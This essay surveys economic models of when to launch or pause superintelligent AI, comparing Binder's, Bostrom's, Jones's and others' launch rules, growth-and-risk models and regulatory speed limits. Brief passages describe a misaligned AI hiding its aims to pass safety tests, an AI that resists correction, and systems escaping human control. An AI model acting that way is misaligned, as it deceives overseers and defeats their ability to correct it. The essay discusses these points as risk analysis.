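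Let δ be the extinction risk of launching now, and let it fall at a continuous rate k as safety work advances. Waiting another year raises the chance of a successful launch by about k × δ. It also exposes humanity to the yearly hazard, which destroys a chance of success worth λ × (1 − δ). The planner should wait while the gain is larger than the loss, and launch when the two are equal, at

δ = λ/(λ + k).

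With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year (k = 0.105), the planner should launch when the risk has fallen to 0.9%. If the background hazard is 0.4% a year, that threshold rises to 3.7%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Selfish actors should accept more risk from launching AI. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the launch risk fell to 8.7%, whereas humanity as a whole would do better to wait for 0.9%. Safety research can therefore prompt a launch that is too early for humanity. If a published technique cut the risk from 12% to 6%, for example, the government would launch instead of waiting.

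### Bostrom's launch rule

Bostrom keeps the same structure but counts ordinary deaths as the danger of waiting. He assumes that people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one, and that they may discount later years at rate ρ. A successful launch is then worth V = 1/(m₁ + ρ) years of life to each person alive at the time.

Another year of waiting gives each person a year of ordinary life, worth 1. It also makes the launch safer, which is worth k × δ × V. Against this, some people die before the launch and the rest have to wait longer for its benefits, which together cost (m₀ + ρ) × (1 − δ) × V. Setting the gains equal to the cost and dividing by V gives

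m₁ + ρ + kδ = (m₀ + ρ)(1 − δ),

and therefore

δ = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + k).

If an AI has a launch risk of 50% that falls by 20% a year, k is 0.223. In Bostrom's model without discounting, people should launch it when the risk reaches 0.0243/0.248, or 9.8%, which takes 7.3 years. Binder's planner, with a background hazard of 0.1%, would wait 21 years for the same AI. Most of the difference arises because Bostrom counts every death during the wait as a loss, while Binder counts only the end of humanity.

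The table gives the best wait for other cases, again without discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

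Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years where this one gives 31, which is the result of his formula. Waits are longest when safety work reduces the risk slowly, but fast enough to justify waiting. If the risk falls by 90% a year, a short wait removes most of it. A fall of 1% a year from a starting risk of 50% is too slow to justify waiting, because a year's delay removes only half a percentage point of risk while 2.5% of people die.

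These waits are too short because the 2.5% death rate is about three times the real one. Using today's rate of 0.8% lowers the launch risk in the 50% example from 9.8% to 3.2% and lengthens the wait from 7.3 years to about 12. The true wait is a little shorter than that, since the death rate among people alive now will rise as they age. Still, much of the urgency in Bostrom's results comes from giving everyone the same yearly risk of death, which moves deaths that are decades away into the next few years.

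### When impatience shortens the wait

Discounting at first makes people more willing to wait. With ρ at 3%, the centuries that a successful launch would add are worth much less, while dying in the launch is nearly as bad as before. In the 50% example, the acceptable risk falls to 8.7% and the wait rises to 7.8 years.

The effect is far larger when progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the advice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If it starts at 80% and falls by 0.1% a year, Bostrom gets a wait of 612 years, which amounts to never launching, because fewer than 2,000 of today's eight billion people would still be alive by then in his model.

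The effect reverses if AI also makes each year of life better. Let a year after the launch be q times as good as a year before it. The launch rule becomes

δ = (m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ)/q)/(m₀ + ρ + k).

| Quality of life after launch (today = 1) | Wait with no discounting | Wait with ρ at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 years | 7.8 years |
| 2 | 7.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 10 | 7.2 years | 4.4 years |
| No limit | 7.2 years | 4.2 years |

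An impatient person cares less about living for centuries, but also dislikes putting up with an ordinary life while a much better one is available. When q is above 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/k, the second effect is stronger and a higher discount rate shortens the wait. In this example the threshold is 1.11, which means AI must make each year more than 11% better.

As q grows without limit, the acceptable risk approaches (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + k), which is 20% at a 3% discount rate. So even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching immediately at a 50% risk, because people can improve their chance of reaching that future by waiting.

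Bostrom's main results assume that AI doubles the quality of life (q = 2). Money alone can't do that if γ, the curvature of utility over consumption, is 2. In Jones's calibration, unlimited wealth then raises the utility of an average American year only from 6 to 7, which makes q 1.17. At that q, the discount rate hardly changes the wait, which is 7.3 years without discounting and 7.1 years at 3%. To double the quality of life, AI would have to bring much better health, or new kinds of goods that raise the ceiling on utility.

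### Curvature over years of life

Bostrom's main results also use a curvature of 0.26 over years of life, which is a different quantity from γ. With this curvature, a person's total of x discounted, quality-adjusted years is valued in proportion to x^0.74. He takes it from studies in which the exponent is usually between 0.65 and 0.85.

This makes people somewhat more cautious. With q at 2 and ρ at 3%, the wait in the 50% example rises from 5.6 to 6.5 years. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the recommended wait rises from zero to 1.1 years. Curvature matters most for early launches, because people who die in one lose nearly all their remaining years, including the first few, which are worth the most.

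Even so, the risk at launch stays high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people should wait 8.4 years and then launch, accepting a 21% chance that everyone dies.

### A short pause once the system exists

Risk probably won't fall at a steady rate. Before anyone has built a superintelligent system, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once one exists, they can study it directly under controlled conditions and perhaps use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

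In one of his scenarios, the system is ready now. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. Together the first two periods cut the risk by almost half in 1.3 years, while the following five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pauses, with q at 2, ρ at 3% and curvature at 0.26, are

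| Risk when the system is ready | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

All of these pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows. This is good evidence that a pause should last as long as safety work is going quickly, but it is no evidence that this period will last 1.3 years, because nobody has yet measured the rates of safety progress.

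The same assumption can justify building the system quickly and then pausing before launch, which is the basis of Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In another scenario, the system is five years away, and the risk, now 50%, falls by only 5% a year until then. If society could build the system immediately, Bostrom's planner would do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch once the risk had fallen to 26%.

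Without the rush, the same pause would come five years later and bring the risk down to 20%. Rushing therefore adds about six percentage points of extinction risk, or 470 million expected deaths. At today's death rate, it would save at most the 310 million people who would otherwise die during those five years. Rushing is still better in the model because the model assumes a death rate about three times today's and assumes that people are impatient for a better life. The case for a late pause depends on neither assumption, so it is stronger than the case for rushing.

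The death rate could also change once the system exists. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, because AI just short of superintelligence could help people make bioweapons or set off a major war, while new medicines take years to reach patients. If mortality doubled, the best pause for an 80% risk would be 2.6 years instead of 6.3. If it fell at once to 1/1,400, the pause would be 18 years.

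### Letting tests decide

So far, we have assumed that the planner knows the risk. Bostrom also considers a planner who knows only that the risk when the system is ready is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 40% risk fails the test 40% of the time, so the tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

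After the first cut of a fifth, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 40%. If the system passes a test at that point, Bayes' rule lowers the average to 24%. If it fails, the average rises to 64%. The best plan is then a rule for responding to results instead of a fixed date. Tests can lead to an earlier or a later launch:

| Scenario | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
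|---|---|---|---|---|
| System ready now, 10% yearly progress after the first 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| System ready in five years, 10% yearly progress until then | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

In the first scenario, tests raise the average risk slightly but save two years, and the planner still gains. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, expected utility rises by 0.06% to 3.6%. He attributes these small gains to his assumptions that researchers can test only rarely and that each test detects little. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge act on them.

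Bostrom also assumes that dangerous systems fail safety tests more often than safe ones. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its aims or abilities. If the most dangerous systems can recognize a test and pass it, passing is much weaker evidence of safety, and a planner who updates by Bostrom's formula will launch too soon.

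### Priority to the old, the sick and the poor

People with little time left should want an earlier launch. In the 50% example, without discounting, someone who expects to live another 10 years should wait 2.2 years, and someone with 60 years left should wait 9 years. People whose lives are hard also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

Many philosophers and economists hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favors a shorter wait, because the old, the sick and the poor would all gain from it. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower.

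Old people are less clearly worse off than young ones, since they have already had long lives. In reply, Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less. He thinks the total length of a life is a better measure. By that measure, the worst-off people in rich countries are those around 80, because younger people can expect decades of further medical progress and the very oldest have already outlived most others.

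However, Bostrom ranks people by how long they would live if nobody launched superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead give the most weight to whoever ends up with the shortest life. If the launch fails, the shortest lives would be those of children, since a child who dies at 10 has lived far less than someone who dies at 80 while waiting. This version of prioritarianism favors a longer wait.

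### Pausing an AI that stays dangerous

Bostrom assumes that all the danger of AI comes at launch, while in Houlden's extension of Jones it lasts for as long as the AI runs. The AI raises annual growth from 2% to 30% and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, which a six-month pause cuts to 0.95% or 0.9%. Society chooses how long to run the AI, and always runs it for longer after a pause because the AI is safer.

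The pause raises total discounted welfare by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by about 0.4% in the worst. Houlden finds that a pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. When γ is low, society wants to run the AI for a long time, so it benefits from the lower yearly risk for more years.

The losses he reports at higher values of γ are hard to reproduce. With γ = 2 and ρ = 4%, society would run this AI for about 3.4 years and face a total risk of about 3.3%. The six-month delay lowers total welfare by about 0.1%, since extra consumption adds little at that curvature. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.9% raises welfare by about 0.3%, so the pause is worthwhile. Even a cut to 0.95% slightly outweighs the loss from the delay.

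Houlden also lets society choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the cases that favor waiting, the best pauses include one of five years, which lowers the yearly risk to 0.6%, and one of 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27%. He originally found that most other cases justified no pause. In August 2025 he reported that this part of his code had mistakenly stopped at a local optimum instead of finding the best pause overall. The corrected code gives pauses in some of the cases where he had found none.

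The model leaves out medical progress, so pausing AI in the model delays wealth but not cures. Houlden also cautions that pausing is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety research during the pause.

### People who don't exist yet

Critics of Bostrom's paper mostly object to its starting assumption that only people alive today count. One reader on the forum where he posted it compared this to advising someone who wants to survive no matter how many others die. That reader thought the rest of the paper adds little once Bostrom assumes that it is acceptable for humanity to risk everything to make one generation immortal, and that only AI can do this.

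Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complex ethics, or one party in a "moral parliament," and thinks it is worth working out what each party would want. He had done the same for the opposite view in earlier papers that counted all possible future people. He added that governments are even narrower than his model, since they care little about people in other countries. The reader answered that giving future people less weight is very different from not caring whether any exist.

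The reader is right about that difference, and it can change the answer a good deal. Suppose each living person valued humanity's survival as much as the 1,400 years that a successful launch would give them. The best wait in the 50% example, without discounting, would rise from 7.3 to 10.8 years. At ten times that value, it would be almost 20 years. But the best wait also depends on how fast the risk falls, and it ranges from zero to decades even when only living people count.

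### What people want besides more years

Readers also complained that the model counts years of life and how good they are, but not what people want. They mentioned wanting their children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world they understand. One compared the model to a planner scheduling surgery without asking the patient.

Bostrom expects the effects of concern for relatives to roughly cancel, since an old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake and a young person may prefer an earlier one for a parent's. This is reasonable for living relatives, but it doesn't cover a wish for humanity to continue.

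A defender could say that people are confused and would, on reflection, want the extra centuries. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls that a kind of paternalism. He doesn't rule out all paternalism, but he rejects a version that accepts a 95% chance of everyone being killed for the sake of much longer lives.

Some outcomes could also be worse than death. One reader thought that a near miss at making AI safe might leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it. If a failed launch would be as bad as a successful one would be good, the acceptable risk in the 50% example halves to 4.9%, and the wait rises from 7.3 to 10.4 years. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people could accept a higher risk of misalignment than of extinction. Neither he nor his critics estimate how likely these outcomes are, and the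 two corrections could easily be similar in size.

### Whether the result supports a policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions." Häggström regards Bostrom's restriction to existing people as "a kind of deniability clause" that lets him disown the conclusion whenever someone objects, even though he chose to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later. Häggström also fears that policymakers will take the numbers literally and that the paper will encourage Amodei to press ahead.

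Bostrom states this restriction in his title and in the second sentence of his abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in February 2026. But his conclusions are easy to quote without it, especially the surgery comparison and the slogan about the harbor. He also calls it "clear" in the paper that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but only "plausible" in the version he posted online, which was still marked 1.0 in August 2026.

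His own caution about policy comes mostly from the ways pauses can go wrong. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good. It might exempt the military, or move the work to less careful countries. If hardware and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. One reader replied that pausing too early was a fair worry in 2023 but no longer in 2026.

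Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which a leading company uses up its own lead, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. A government ban could last longer than it should, and a strictly enforced global ban could become permanent.

A pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps deciding to get into the cold water in another minute. Even if nobody procrastinates, the people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they will have decades left to live and a good reason to wait a little longer. By the time they are old, younger people with the same reason to wait will have replaced them.

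## When growth itself changes the risk

A permanent pause would leave people living with whatever dangerous technology they already had. Binder's model treats that danger as a fixed yearly hazard, but the danger depends on what people invent and how much they spend to protect themselves, and both change as people get richer. Some economists conclude that faster growth could make humanity safer in the long run, which would weaken the case for a pause.

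### Why richer people want more safety

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) modeled an economy where some inventions raise consumption, some save lives and some threaten them. He found that the value of life may rise faster than consumption. If it does, society should put more of its research into safety, and growth should slow, in some cases to zero.

Whether this happens depends on γ. If γ is 1 or more, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, v(c), rises as people get richer, as in the AI models. If γ = 0.8 and v(c) = 6 today, v(c) falls toward 5 as people get richer.

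In one version of the model, research resembles Russian roulette, because every new technology might kill everyone. Suppose each technology raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Under Jones's stopping rule, a society with γ = 2 stops research once v(c) reaches 10. A society with γ = 0.8 continues until it goes extinct, because its v(c) never reaches 10.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that growth is not harmful in itself in Jones's fuller model. Growth and safety compete for researchers, and growth slows because researchers move to safety work.

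### A hazard that rises and then falls

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, built on this framework but made growth itself dangerous. In his model the hazard is proportional to

C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is consumption and H is the amount of safety goods. If both exponents are 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the hazard falls only if safety goods grow faster than 2%. A richer society shifts more of its effort to safety, so the hazard can rise at first and fall later. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar pattern for inequality. Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may now be in a "time of perils," able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the economy and safety research has rapidly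 diminishing returns.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected that technology, rather than consumption, plausibly drives the danger, according to Harris (2023), in *Summary*. People who bought fewer goods would still know how to engineer a virus. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, therefore tie the hazard to the level of technology, A. Society could consume A but chooses to consume only a share x of it, which makes the hazard

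δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard, while giving up half of potential consumption for safety cuts it to a quarter. The model assumes β is larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all its new output on safety would become safer.

Now consider raising x by 1%. Consumption rises by 1%, which adds 1% of C^(1−γ) to utility. The hazard rises by β%, which costs β% of δ × V, where V is the expected discounted welfare of the future. While technology is primitive, the gain is larger even at x = 1, so society spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises. Later the best policy makes the two equal:

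δ = C^(1−γ)/(β × V).

If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling and V levels off, so the hazard falls as consumption grows. With γ = 2, each doubling of consumption eventually halves the hazard. With γ = 1, V keeps growing, but the hazard falls only as 1/t, where t is time. With γ below 1, V eventually grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the hazard settles at a constant.

The probability of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the hazard over all future years. A hazard of 0.2% that falls by 0.4% a year adds up to 0.5, which leaves a 61% chance of survival. A hazard that stays constant or falls as 1/t adds up to infinity, which makes catastrophe certain. In this model, humanity can therefore survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1. The curvature that eventually makes society safe here also leads Jones's planner to reject a risky AI.

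Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with γ = 1.5, ρ = 2% and technology that grows by 2% a year. They start it in 1949 and set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. In this example, the hazard peaks at just under 0.2% around 2049, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

The hazard eventually falls even if the planner cares little about the distant future. The discount rate, ρ, affects when the hazard peaks and how high. Halving ρ to 1% would bring the peak forward by about 20 years and raise the chance of survival to roughly 78%.

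### Why faster growth can lower total risk

If the hazard depends on the level of technology, the risk at each level is the hazard multiplied by the time society spends at that level. Moving through the same levels twice as fast halves the total risk. In the illustration, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, and stopping all technological progress for ten years lowers it by about the same amount.

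Stopping forever makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard never reaches zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again. If this happened enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe.

Safety spending strengthens the case for growth in two ways. Faster growth means people can afford to be cautious sooner, and the prospect of a better future gives them more reason to protect it now.

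However, this assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. Let the hazard start at 1% a year and be proportional to A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time in years. If A grows with the square root of 1 + t, the hazard adds up to 2% over all time. If A grows faster, in proportion to 1 + t, the sum is infinite and extinction is certain. AI safety is partly like this, to the extent that researchers need time to study each system and money can't replace that time.

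A pause in frontier AI also differs from a halt in all technology. During the pause, vaccines would keep improving and people would keep getting richer, so they would lose only the safety gains that depend on frontier AI.

### Danger from existing systems and from new ones

The danger discussed so far comes from having a technology, which makes it a state risk. Developing new technology can also carry a transition risk. For AI, Gan separates the danger of operating a model from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause stops the danger from training while it lasts, but not the danger from operating existing models. If developers then resume at the same speed with no new safety knowledge, they still face the whole transition risk, and the pause has only added months of state risk.

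Slowing down differs from pausing because the speed of a transition may affect its danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. Suppose one step in capability takes a year at full speed and carries a 4% risk. The table shows the effect of taking two years instead, with the yearly risks simply added.

| How the yearly risk depends on speed | Yearly risk at half speed | Total for the step |
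|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ζ = 0) | 4% | 8% |
| In proportion (ζ = 1) | 2% | 4% |
| With the square of speed (ζ = 2) | 1% | 2% |

Jones's roulette model is the middle case, where total risk depends only on the number of steps taken. Slowing down makes each step safer if the danger per unit of time rises more than in proportion to speed, perhaps because hurried developers skip tests.

When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed is a compromise. With ζ = 2, it is the speed at which the two yearly risks are equal. Suppose existing systems pose a risk of 0.1% a year and developing new ones at full speed adds 10% a year. The safest speed is then a tenth of full speed, which lowers the total risk of making one year's worth of full-speed progress from 10.1% to 2%. If existing systems posed a risk of 2.5% a year, the safest speed would be half of full speed.

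If there is any state risk, the safest speed is above zero, as explained in a passage quoted in the newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high." But a positive rate can still be far below the current one, as the example shows, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether AI is now moving too fast.

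Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model is more favorable to speed. Once society is spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), a threshold that equals 5 in their illustration. The risk falls because one safety effort can cover several experiments at once. When two experiments run together, people give up consumption for one period instead of two. This assumption fits monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works however many laboratories are active, but not equipment that every laboratory must have. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the advantage. Tests of individual AI models seem closer to the laboratory equipment.

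### When nobody buys enough safety

The hazard falls in these models because whoever sets safety policy weighs the loss of the whole future against the cost of safety. But a company or government bears only part of that loss. If it bears a tenth, it acts as if V were a tenth as large. In the illustration, it would then start spending on safety about 80 years later, the hazard would peak near 0.9% a year, and the chance of survival would fall from 65% to about 10%.

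Even under bad policy of this kind, the hazard eventually falls, and it falls sooner with faster growth, so slower growth is not safer. The outcome is worse if the share of the loss that decision-makers bear keeps shrinking as more companies and countries acquire dangerous technology. If technology grows by 2% a year, a decline in that share of just 0.5% a year would stop the hazard from ever falling. Catastrophe would then be certain to happen eventually, though slower development could postpone it.

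Rivalry may also keep societies from becoming more cautious as they grow richer. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are."

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a slowdown can lower total risk if policy fails badly enough for long enough, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that current policy is far from optimal. Such a failure is quite plausible for AI because companies fear losing their lead. Even then, a slowdown helps only if people use the time to let safety catch up, for example by agreeing on rules that also bind their rivals.

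### Danger that appears after the launch

AI could also take over the decisions about safety. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that runs the economy and resists correction. It might pursue a goal that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, or it might serve people well at first but ignore side effects that grow with the economy. In the second case, nobody spends more on safety as wealth increases, so the hazard never starts to fall.

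They calculate the probability of doom as

p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄],

where p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all human work arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that it can't be corrected if they go wrong later. If each is 50%, the result is 19%. A pause that only helped developers set the right goals at launch would leave the last danger in place.

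With γ = 2, ρ = 3% and AI growth of 30% a year, Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 1 in 100,000. If AI were certain to cause extinction later, it would be worth developing only if extinction were at least 379 years away. These results are strict mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner scale utility. Their figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. With γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, instead of six times. At six times, the acceptable immediate risk in the same model rises to about 8%, and the minimum delay before extinction falls to 85 years.

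The scaling matters much less with γ = 1, where it makes a year of life worth about 11 times a year's consumption. The highest acceptable immediate risk is then about 45%. If the danger instead mounts as the economy grows, the planner would accept a hazard that starts at 0.9% a year and rises by about 0.026 percentage points each year. With γ = 2, faster growth would still outweigh a small enough hazard, so Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the planner would never accept mounting danger is a little too strong.

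Even with γ = 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. When consumption grows by 30% a year, that loss is the same as being seven years behind. If ordinary growth continued in the meantime, the planner would postpone the takeoff by about eight years to remove that risk, or about six years if a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption.

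## Learning before committing, and limits set without a price

The calculations so far mostly assume that the planner knows the probability of disaster. When nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous, waiting can be worthwhile because people may find out. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 15% chance of also doing 5 of damage in each. Adopting it for both periods is worth 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5 on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose also that adoption is irreversible, and that by the second period people will know whether the technology is harmful. If they wait, they lose the first period's benefit but adopt the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 85% × 1 = 0.85 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.35 more than adopting immediately, and economists call this gain from keeping a choice open "option value".

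This result depends on irreversibility. If people could drop the technology once they learned it was harmful, they should adopt it immediately, for an average gain of 0.25 in the first period and 0.85 in the second.

### Gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to an economy with many sectors. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at an unknown date, after which some of the sectors using it can't switch back and suffer lasting damage. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first, and the most dangerous ones should wait until the planner is fairly sure.

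In their example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology can't switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

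A better technology should spread more slowly because its damage grows with its capability. At the model's discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount, while one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times. But the safest sectors should start sooner when growth is faster, after about nine years if the technology improves by 3.8% a year and about 18 if it improves by 2.6%.

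These waits are long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so little is lost by waiting at first. If it started out 50% better, full adoption would take about 29 years in the slower case and 56 in the faster one. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which excludes explosive growth, and its planner is risk-neutral, as if γ were zero. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

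The assumption that damage grows with technology is reasonable for cyberattacks but poor for extinction. With γ = 2, the average American's utility is already near its ceiling, so extinction becomes only slightly worse as people get richer. Waiting still has option value, but the argument that faster growth calls for slower adoption largely disappears.

### When people learn only by using the technology

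Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers what happens if they learn only by using it. (Gans is a different economist from Gan, whose models appear throughout these pages.)

In the two-period example, suppose that the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology in the first period. Waiting now teaches people nothing, and adopting the technology blindly in the second period is worth only 0.25. If adoption is irreversible, the best choice is to start with about 71% of the economy, which is worth 0.55. If it is reversible, everyone should adopt the technology at once. They should do so even if the chance of harm is as high as 33%, compared with a limit of 20% if they couldn't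 learn. (These figures come from solving the model directly, because two formulas in the January 2024 manuscript contain misprints.)

Gans mostly has in mind harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which people can notice and respond to. Laboratory tests may miss these harms because the harms depend on how millions of people change their behavior. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a middle course in which the regulator either allows immediate release or requires a limited trial and uses the trial's results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the system.

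Extinction is different because nobody would survive to learn from it. Using AI can still teach people about extinction risk if warning signs appear first, such as a dangerous system's failed attempt to escape human control. The case for learning through use therefore depends on whether warnings come while people can still switch the system off.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. A company decides how far to expand the technology at each date and can never reverse the expansion. The company may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures a large share of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

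The regulator works out the path it would choose using only its own information, and makes that path an upper limit. As evidence comes in, the limit rises or stays the same. A pause that lasts until developers meet a safety condition is one example of such a limit. The company may always go more slowly than the limit allows.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee over everything the company might know or want. If the company knows nothing extra and pushes up to the limit, the regulator gets the outcome it would have chosen itself. If the company holds back, it probably has bad news or expects to learn something, and because the company is risk-loving, any reason strong enough to restrain it also justifies restraint for society. With a finite number of technology levels, the speed limit is also the only rule that both provides this guarantee and never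 gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

The worst case here concerns only the company. The regulator still has to set the limit using a probability that the technology is harmful and a value for each outcome. For extinction, γ, ρ and the value of survival therefore matter as much as before.

Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have since caused no significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. But years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety if most of the danger comes at higher levels of capability. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month period. Suppose AI is equally likely to be safe or to carry the 75% risk in that scenario. After 15 months without a catastrophe, the chance that it is dangerous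 has fallen only from 50% to 41%.

### A cap on monthly hazard

A regulator could instead limit the danger directly, without valuing anything. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a regulator who promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and that no advance in capability will be delayed by more than a year. The scenario begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control.

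Without any safety research, the final system's hazard would be 57 times the cap. Researchers would need to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all the laboratory's computing power, so the work would take about 17 months, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

One policy that can keep them is to learn first and then resume. The laboratory does only safety research for a year, while its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat the full-speed path of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Customers get no services for 30 months but lose only 13% of the value of five years of services, because most of that value comes in the later years.

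This policy works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. Under the policy, the risk of catastrophe is 8% at that minimum and 2% at the assumed productivity. The 75% risk at full speed also uses the assumed productivity, so comparing it with 8% understates how much the policy helps.

Gan describes these magnitudes as "judgments, not estimates." Both the 75% and the productivity of safety research are based on the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures. Gan also cites a figure of 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety. The required productivity stays the same if the assumed risk is lower and the cap is tightened in proportion.

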